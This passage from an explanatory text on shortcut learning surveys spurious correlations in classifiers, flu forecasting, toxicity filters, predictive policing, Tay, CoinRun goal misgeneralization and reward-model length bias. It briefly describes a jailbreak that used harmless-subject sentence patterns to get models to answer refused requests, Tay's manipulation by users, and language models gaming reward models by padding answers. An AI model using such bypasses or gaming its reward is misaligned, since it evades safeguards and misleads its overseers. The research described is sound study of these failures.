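When r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue lowers a majority example's margin by 2w, which is at least 1.2, so an example with the minimum margin of 1 becomes misclassified. When r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so the same example is still classified correctly. As the minority shrinks, r falls towards zero and the model relies more on the cue.

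The proof is for linear rules, but the researchers report failures in deeper networks that fit the same argument. In one experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels that a person would not see. Checking only whether tint and animal went together would not have revealed the problem.

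### A target that needs two inputs combined

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, studies a network that has to build its intended cue out of several inputs, as a network must do to recognise a shape from pixels. None of the proofs above covers this situation, and the paper treats about the smallest case of it. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Knowing only one of the two doesn't help predict the label, just as knowing the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether a stairway light with a switch at each end is on. The third number is the incidental cue, which equals the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

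LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network with one hidden layer, trained by SGD with fresh examples at every step. They divide its training into three phases.

- In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third number comes to have the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. From then on, the unit pushes the answer towards the incidental cue.
- The weights on the third number then grow exponentially. The weights that detect the XOR pattern grow at a similar rate but with a much smaller head start, by a factor of about the square root of d. For 10,000 inputs, that is a hundredfold. By the end of this phase, the network answers according to the third number on nearly all examples.
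- The last phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples already have large margins, so the incidental weights grow more slowly, but they still grow. The gradient for the XOR pattern shrinks exponentially as they do.

The theorem describes the network after it has trained for long enough that it would have learned XOR if the third number had been noise. With high probability, its accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, where d is the number of inputs and C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0.

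This matches the hand calculation's result in a setting where the network does have to learn the intended cue, but it relies on a strong assumption. The minority share must shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, so the incidental cue is almost perfect in the limit. The bound 1/log d falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million, and because the theorem describes a limit, we cannot use it to determine whether a minority share of 5% is small enough in a given dataset. Only the last phase requires the assumption; the incidental weights grow exponentially at any fixed minority share λ below one half.

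With a larger minority, the XOR pattern seems able to grow after the incidental weights overshoot and the misclassified minority examples push them back down. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several hidden units learned the pattern after about 500 steps while others kept the incidental cue, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. This separation between units gives some support to methods that correct a network by retraining only its last layer.

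LaBonte and Muthukumar also work out when the intended cue should overtake the incidental one, using a simplified model of a single unit. With g = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the incidental weight settles at √g. If the intended weight starts at a small value w₀, it grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)g and catches up at

time = ln(√g / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)g]

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table applies this to a starting value of 0.001.

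| Minority share λ | Growth rate of the intended weight | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

Under this model, the network takes about thirty times as long to learn the intended cue when the minority is one in a thousand examples as when it is one in ten. A developer who stopped training at the usual time would see a network that had learned only the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this part of their evidence preliminary because the simplified model leaves out interactions between units. All their results are limited to networks with one hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, and a single cue of each kind.

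### The effect of model size

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that under one method of training, larger networks depended more on simple rules, even though they can represent more complicated ones. The researchers varied the size of the model while giving each group equal total weight in the loss, so that a mistake on a blond man in CelebA counted far more than one on a dark-haired woman.

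| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | networks large enough to fit every training example | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | best small model | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | models large enough to fit every training example | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy, by contrast, improved with size. The large models classified every minority example in the training set correctly, but only by memorising them.

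Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In the invented collection of 1,000 cows and camels, the rule based on the ground was wrong 50 times. A rule based on shape that was right 90% of the time in every group would be wrong 100 times. A small model cannot memorise either set of exceptions, so the extra weight on the minority gives the ground rule a high loss. A large model can memorise either set, and the ground rule leaves it fewer exceptions to memorise. Memorising takes larger weights and gradient descent favours small ones, so training favours the ground rule. The extra weight on the minority no longer matters, because a model that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight.

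Experiments match the explanation's predictions. In simulated data where the majority made up 90% of examples, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large models had about 45%. When the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the incidental cue with noise, larger models did better than small ones in every group. They also proved that, for a linear model with many noise inputs, worst-group accuracy can be at most one third when the model is large and above three quarters when it is small. The proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

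Larger models did worse on the minority when developers tried to protect it by reweighting, because a large enough model could satisfy the reweighted loss by memorising. This does not mean that large models are generally more prone to shortcuts. Without the reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) examined ordinary training more widely and found that larger models did as well as or better than smaller ones on the worst group in almost all settings. Improvement was more likely in models already trained on other data, as most models now in use have been.

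More recent evidence comes from language models that are thousands of times larger. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. All three had learned from the same example answers, which contained accidental regularities. For instance, answers to requests containing the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to give the code without an introductory sentence, and answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian tended to be short. The researchers tested three such regularities by adding the trigger to a request and measuring how the answer changed. Every version had learned them, despite the fiftyfold range in size. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. The evidence is narrow because it covers only three regularities in one family of models.

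## Biases and false alarms from uncurated data

The Tülu 3 models picked up unplanned regularities from their example answers. Such regularities are common in uncurated data, which is data taken as found, without checking which features occur together. Web pages, search logs and comments are examples. Some of the regularities occur by chance, but many have a cause that a careful collector could have removed, like the schedule behind the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

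### Chance matches among many candidates

Suppose a researcher has 100 weekly figures for a disease and a million unrelated candidate cues. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two series rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). For two unrelated series of n independent values, the coefficient varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. A coefficient above 0.3 is more than three standard deviations above zero and occurs about 12 times in 10,000. About 1,200 of the million candidates will therefore correlate above 0.3 by chance, and the highest coefficient will be about 0.45.

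Adding the lucky cues together makes them look much better. If k cues each correlate with the disease at r and are otherwise unrelated to one another, their sum correlates with it at

kr / √[k²r² + k(1 − r²)]

For 45 cues with r = 0.3, this comes to 0.90, but only on the 100 weeks the researcher used to choose the cues. On new weeks, the expected correlation is zero.

A held-back test set reveals chance matches, as long as it wasn't used to choose the cues, so they are more like overfitting than like shortcuts. More observations also help. With 400 weeks, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and almost certainly none of the million cues would exceed 0.3.

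These numbers are valid only if the weekly figures are independent, which is rarely true of a disease. One bad week tends to follow another, and each winter resembles the last. Four years of weekly flu data contain about 200 figures but only four winters, and anything that rises in winter will match all four.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used web searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the same figure from doctors but takes a week or two to publish it.

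In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) chose their search terms by separately testing the weekly counts of each of the 50 million most common American searches against the CDC figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the searches by average fit, added up the counts for larger and larger sets of the top searches, and kept the top 45 because their total best matched weeks left out of the fitting. The finished model correlated at 0.90 with the figures they had fitted it to, and at 0.97 with the figures for 42 later weeks.

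All 45 searches had some connection with flu, but 19 of the next 55 in the ranking had none. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, and number 81 was "oscar nominations". The developers reported that the cut-off excluded such terms automatically, though the story is often retold as if they had removed them by hand.

Winter is a confounder that brings both the basketball season and the flu season, so the match between basketball searches and flu is not really due to chance. Requiring a search to fit in nine regions screens out chance matches, but it gives little protection against this one because winter comes to all nine. Testing on the 42 later weeks gives little protection either, because they also contained an ordinary winter.

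The H1N1 pandemic reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the usual winter flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the original model's correlation with the CDC figures was 0.91 before the pandemic and 0.29 during its first wave, from March to August. The correlation rose to 0.92 in the autumn wave, but the estimates were too low. Searches for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the original model's search volume, and models built on those searches alone underestimated the pandemic. The search "symptoms of flu" continued to track it closely.

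We would expect this if the model had partly learned to recognise winter chest illness instead of flu. But Cook and colleagues also mention other possible reasons. People who fall ill in summer may use different search terms, and early in the pandemic people seem to have seen a doctor more readily for mild symptoms, which would have raised the CDC figures.

Google released a new model that September with about 160 search terms. Of these, 72% contained the word "flu", up from 14% in the previous model. The new model correlated at 0.95 with the first wave, though Google had used data from that wave to fit it.

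The new model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC figure was 4.52% (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*). It also put that season's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

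Most of the search terms were by then directly about flu, so neither chance nor a shared winter season explains these errors well, although people often cite them as a lesson about chance correlations. Copeland and colleagues, who worked on the service at Google, attribute the errors to heavy news coverage, which led worried people to search for flu. Their software removed sudden spikes in searches, which usually last three to seven days, but it was not designed for a surge that lasted a whole season.

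Critics replied that one season's news could not explain two years of overestimates, and they suspected changes to the search engine. Google announced in 2011 that it was suggesting related searches to users, and it announced in 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not rise.

The formula also contributed because it added the searches together, so a surge in one popular term could raise the whole estimate. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. A model that gave each search its own weight lowered the estimate to 5.82%, which was still too high.

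In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that the service was better than its reputation. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so they compared the service with the CDC's early figures, which officials have to work with. The service's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the early figures outside 2012–13, and 33 times as large in 2012–13. Combining the search estimates with CDC data from the preceding weeks cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, to below that of the early CDC figures. The searches contained useful information about flu, but the service needed the slower official data to keep its estimates from drifting.

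### Words that appear mostly in abuse

Words can become incidental cues because people use them more in some kinds of comments than in others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues examined a filter that they and others at Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent, had built to detect toxic comments. They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The training data were 127,820 comments, each labelled by human raters, from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another.

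The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in their test set, then the share of comments with a given word that were toxic is

(frequency in toxic comments ÷ frequency in all comments) × 9.6%

The last column of the table applies this formula to their rounded frequencies.

| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Comments with the word that are toxic |
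|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

By this estimate, the data contained about 370 toxic comments with the word "gay" and 270 harmless ones. A network can reduce its training loss by treating the word as a sign of toxicity, and with so few harmless examples, training does little to teach it when the word is harmless. Early versions of the filter gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

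This was hard to see in the ordinary test set because only one comment in 200 contained the word. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything", and filled them with about 50 words for different groups. At the same threshold, the filter's false positive rate varied widely between words.

### Dialect and labels

A filter can penalise a group of people even if nobody mentions the group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. In their example, Jigsaw's toxicity filter, Perspective, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the two sentences as equally harmless.

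Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used a separate model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, then compared the classifiers' error rates across dialects.

| Collection | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
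| 25,000 tweets | wrongly passed as normal | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | wrongly passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were thus too strict with one dialect and too lenient with the other. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection got 94.3% of the tweets in African American English right and 87.5% of the others. This is probably because so many of the tweets in African American English were labeled "offensive" that a classifier biased toward that label was usually right.

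The way researchers gathered the tweets may explain part of the association. For the smaller collection, they searched for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and 83% of the resulting tweets were labeled "offensive" or "hate speech". Some terms that outsiders use as slurs are friendly among members of the group, so a search for them also finds friendly uses.

The labels were another source of bias. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without any extra information, the workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. When the instructions identified the dialect, this fell to 33.1%. The labels therefore depended on what the raters knew about the speaker, and a filter given only the text lacks that information. The experiment doesn't establish which answers were correct, because three-quarters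 of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all of them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a filter with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose that 1% of the comments on a website are abusive, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 comments, 1,000 are abusive, and the filter flags 900 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless comments. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. In general,

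share of flags that are right = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of comments that are abusive, c is the share of abusive comments the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless comments it flags. If half of the comments were abusive, 95% of the same filter's flags would be right.

A shortcut concentrates false alarms on certain people. Suppose the filter still caught 90% of abuse but had the false alarm rates from Sap and colleagues' smaller collection, wrongly flagging 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. If 1% of tweets in each dialect were abusive, about 2% of the flagged tweets in African American English would actually be abusive, compared with about 9% of those in white-aligned English.

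### Comment filters in 2025 and 2026

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial filters in 2024 on four collections in which half of the texts were hateful. The table gives the filters' error rates on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The last two columns show the results of the formula above for the balanced test and for a website where 1% of comments are hateful.

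| Filter | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Flags that are right, 50% hateful | Flags that are right, 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 96% | 19% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 81% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 78% | 3% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 63% | 2% |

A website could get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more abuse. The real figures could also be worse, because Hartmann and colleagues used only comments that all the human raters agreed on.

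The filters often relied on words that name groups. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it wrongly flagged at least 185 texts. Relying on particular words also makes filters miss abuse that contains no obviously abusive ones. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which express contempt without slurs.

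Perspective is now being phased out, and many websites are turning to large language models that receive their rules as written instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether such models look beyond single words, using 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight systems they compared with Perspective reliably agreed with those judgments, and all eight did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

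The comparison is somewhat unfair to a few of the moderation systems, which report only whether a text is unsafe. Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" result as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although the system might have flagged something else in the post. The models, which included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama and Gemma, were from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

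In another test, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), language models including two versions of Claude labelled 60,668 comments from Civil Comments. When each model flagged 7.5% of the comments, the same share that human raters had called toxic, it caught only 30% to 38% of the comments the raters had flagged. The other 62% to 70% of its flags fell on comments the raters had not considered toxic. Some of these may be reasonable differences of opinion, since people also disagree about what is rude. Still, a website that replaced its human raters with one of these models would remove a largely different set of comments.

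### Regularities learned without labels

Comment filters may pick up biases from raters' labels, but models can also learn unintended associations without labels. Many large models start by learning to predict one part of their data from another, such as the next word on a web page. Such a model can learn an incidental cue because it helps predict what appears nearby.

An early model of this kind gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists until words that occur in similar company have similar vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined vectors learned from a web collection of about 840 billion words. To see whether a word was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, they calculated

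association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

In the word vectors, flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, which matches how people respond in psychological tests. Names common among white Americans were also more closely associated with pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. Men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's names to words about family. These associations reflected which words people had used together, as nobody had labelled a name as pleasant or a career as male.

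Image models can also pick up unintended associations. One common method trains a model to give similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph and different vectors to crops of different photographs. If a hospital prints its name on its X-rays, the printed letters help the model match the crops. A developer who later uses these vectors to detect a disease may unknowingly build a detector that relies on the letters.

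Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that Clever Hans effects were widespread in popular image models trained without labels. In one example, an industrial inspection system learned only from pictures of good products and then had to recognise defective ones. It relied partly on pixel-level detail that had little to do with the defects, and it missed more defects when the software that shrank the pictures changed.

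Language models can also pick up links between the form of a sentence and its subject. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence patterns, meaning common sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If most questions about geography in the training data follow one pattern, a model can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of geography. Models sometimes gave the expected answer to a nonsensical question that kept the pattern, such as "France" for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The link could also make models fail on sensible questions that used an unfamiliar pattern for their subject. Shaib and colleagues also used patterns from harmless subjects to get GPT-4o and a version of OLMo 2 to answer requests that the models would normally refuse.

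### A record of the world or an artefact of collection

Some of these associations describe the world fairly accurately. Caliskan and colleagues also measured how strongly word vectors associated the names of 50 occupations with words for women, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation was about 0.9.

The crabs on dinner plates in ImageNet, by contrast, reflect the habits of a photo-sharing site's users. Sometimes a real difference and an artefact occur together. Communications of the ACM reports that X-rays showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries, where older machines leave recognisable traces in the image. Tuberculosis is more common in many of those countries, but the traces stop predicting it when a clinic buys a new machine.

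One way to tell an accurate association from an artefact of data collection is to compare it with outside figures, such as a census, or with a random sample of the people or things the system will deal with. The association should match them if it is accurate, and weaken or disappear if it is an artefact. The comparison has to be for a specific place and time. The link between "gay" and abuse was accurate for Wikipedia's discussion pages, where 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. On a website with the same amount of abuse but ten times as many harmless comments using the word, the figure would be only 12%.

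An accurate association can still do harm, as Bell and Wang point out, and a system can also exaggerate it. Suppose that 90% of nurses are women, and that a translation program has to choose between "he" and "she" for a nurse whose sex the original text leaves open. If the program always picks the more likely word, it will write "she" every time. It will be right in 90% of cases, the best possible score without more information, but it will be wrong about every male nurse, and its translations will present 100% of these nurses as women.

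### Whether more data or filtering helps

A larger dataset reduces chance associations but can make systematic ones easier for a model to learn. Suppose that toxic and harmless comments are equally common, but a habit of the raters leads them to label 52% of the comments containing a certain harmless word as toxic. With 100 such comments, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the excess of 2 points can't be distinguished from chance. With a million, the standard error is 0.05 points, and the same excess is 40 times the standard error. The bias hasn't changed, but the data now contain enough evidence for a model to learn it. This agrees with a 2021 result by Gardner and colleagues, cited in *UNMASK*, that systematic biases in labelling lead to more pronounced spurious correlations as datasets grow.

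The content of extra training data matters more than the amount. Dixon and colleagues tested this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to their training comments. When the passages contained harmless uses of the words most associated with toxicity, the total difference between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%. When they added the same number of randomly chosen passages instead, the total rose by 5%. The targeted passages reduced the bias with little effect on performance on ordinary comments, where the AUC was about 0.96 in every case. However, they did not remove the bias, and the researchers had to know which words to look for.

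Filtering the data is also risky, because the filter may have learned the same associations. If a developer used Sap and colleagues' classifier trained on the smaller collection to clean tweets for training a language model, it would discard nearly half of the harmless tweets in African American English and about one in eleven of the harmless tweets in white-aligned English. The new model would then be trained on fewer ordinary uses of the dialect, which it needs to learn that the dialect is harmless.

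Removing suspicious cues in advance can also hide a fault in the method. Ginsberg and colleagues considered excluding searches unrelated to flu before they tested any, which would have saved a great deal of computing. They kept the unrelated searches partly because excluding them might have lost useful data, and partly because if those searches had ranked highest, it would have been evidence that the method did not work.

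## Systems that learn from their own results, from rewards and from other models

Google's search suggestions may have distorted the data for its own flu service by raising the search counts behind the estimates. That effect would have been accidental, but some self-learning systems, which find their own rules from data or feedback, are designed so that each decision determines what data they receive next. A false association in the early data can then lead to decisions that keep producing data that seem to support it.

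### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents phone in, from discovered incidents, which officers see for themselves. Officers can discover crime only where the software has sent them. The researchers studied the consequences with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory in which someone repeatedly draws coloured balls from a container and adds new ones according to a rule.

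Suppose that districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but that the records happen to show six crimes in A and four in B. The urn starts with six red balls for A and four black balls for B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A patrol is as likely to find crime in one district as in the other, but 60% of patrols go to A. After the next recorded crime, A's expected share of the balls is therefore

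0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same reasoning applies to every later crime, so the expected share stays at 60% for ever and never moves towards the correct 50%.

Any single run will drift away from 60% by chance before it settles. A known theorem shows that, for these starting numbers, the final share follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. About one run in four ends with A getting more than 70% of the patrols, and about one in four ends with B getting more than A, even though the districts are identical. A longer history with the same imbalance is worse, because the police would be wrong more consistently. With 60 and 40 crimes on record, the mean is still 60% but the standard deviation is only 5 points. Equal districts would rarely produce a record of 60 to 40 by chance, but earlier patrols that favoured A easily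 could.

When the true crime rates differ, the final split of patrols is extreme but no longer depends on luck. Ensign and colleagues give the example of patrols that find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. A split proportional to crime would give the second district 52% of the patrols. In the model, that district eventually gets all of them, because patrols there record slightly more crime on average, which brings more patrols.

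"Eventually" can mean a very long time, however. If we ignore chance, the count in the second district grows as the 1.1th power of the count in the first. If the first district starts with six records and the second with four, their counts become equal at about 350 each, but the second doesn't receive 90% of the patrols until the records contain more than ten trillion crimes. For rates this close, the theorem describes the direction of drift, not an outcome any city would reach.

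Larger differences take effect sooner. The researchers ran the urn for 1,000 simulated days using the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. They took estimates of drug use, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, as the true rates. They also gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a widely used commercial program. The first district should have had 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulations converged on sending every patrol there.

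Calls from residents weaken the loop because they come in whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula in the same work gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, regardless of where the police go. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is uneven.

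Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. This means keeping a record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If crime is equally common in both districts and patrols find it with probability λ, the chance of adding a record on a given day is

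district A: 0.6 × λ × 0.4 = 0.24λ

district B: 0.4 × λ × 0.6 = 0.24λ

The shares of patrols cancel out, so new records reflect only the crime rates. The same filter can be applied to the data going into existing software without changing the program. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's prediction method, the unfiltered predictions varied wildly between runs, while the filtered ones fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction wouldn't help if officers noticed or recorded crime more readily in one district than in the other, because those records would already be wrong when they reached the filter.

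### What is known about Tay

The public can also supply the data a system learns from next, as with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. People often cite it as a system that learned bigotry from its users.

Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some users had made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in the company's chatbot, Tay, but he did not say what the vulnerability was. According to press reports at the time, users got some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat after them. A program can echo a sentence without learning anything from it. Other offensive posts were not simple echoes, so Tay may also have learned from hostile conversations, but Microsoft did not publish how those conversations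 changed its later replies.

Lee also wrote that the company had tested Tay in extensive user studies with diverse groups. Those volunteers were presumably not trying to make it misbehave. The attackers deliberately created a distribution shift from the volunteers' behavior, and testing with more volunteers would not have prepared Tay for it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Policing software and chatbots learn from records of what happened, while in reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from a score for its actions, called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The reward doesn't identify which feature of the situation led to it, so the agent can learn to rely on an incidental cue, just as a classifier can.

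Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. A program generated the levels, so they varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reliably reached the coin in these levels.

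The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. It had learned to move right, which is probably the easier rule and one that simplicity bias would favour.

*CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, shows how the score can hide this. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without aiming for it. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could be due to its greater skill at staying alive.

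The agent might have learned either to move right or to head for the end wall, which had always been next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The same agent had two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. They learned different shortcuts from the same levels, and neither shortcut involved the coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, before the agent had passed through it. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

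Further experiments used other kinds of cue. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, so a useful step towards the reward had become a goal in itself.

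A little variety in training was enough to change the result in CoinRun. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a cue until the cheese was spread over quite a large region around that corner. How much variety is enough seems to depend on the task, and nobody has a rule for predicting it.

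### A wrongly learned goal and a wrongly written reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The agent did badly by that measure once the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

If the designers had instead set a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level, the agent would have behaved the same way in training. After the coin moved, the agent would still have run past it, but would have received a full score. The fault would then have been in the reward itself, because it did not describe what the designers wanted.

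One can distinguish a wrongly learned goal from a wrongly written reward by applying the original reward to what the agent does in the new situation. A low score for skilful behaviour suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal, while a high score for unwanted behaviour suggests that the reward was written wrongly. Training on a wider range of levels can correct a wrongly learned goal, but with a wrongly written reward it would only teach the unwanted behaviour more thoroughly.

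The distinction is harder to draw when the reward comes from a model that itself learned from examples, as it often does for language models.

### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score so that

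probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The language model then trains for high scores. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model gets a wrongly written reward.

Answer length is the best-known incidental cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the ones people choose. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits this will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters' preference may have been only mild, and they would drop it if an answer were absurdly padded, but a language model trained on these scores can raise its score on every question by writing more.

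Length is one of many such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers the number of paragraphs, the amount of bold type, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the share of words the answer has in common with the question. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47 in its experiments, even for reward models whose training was meant to prevent length bias.

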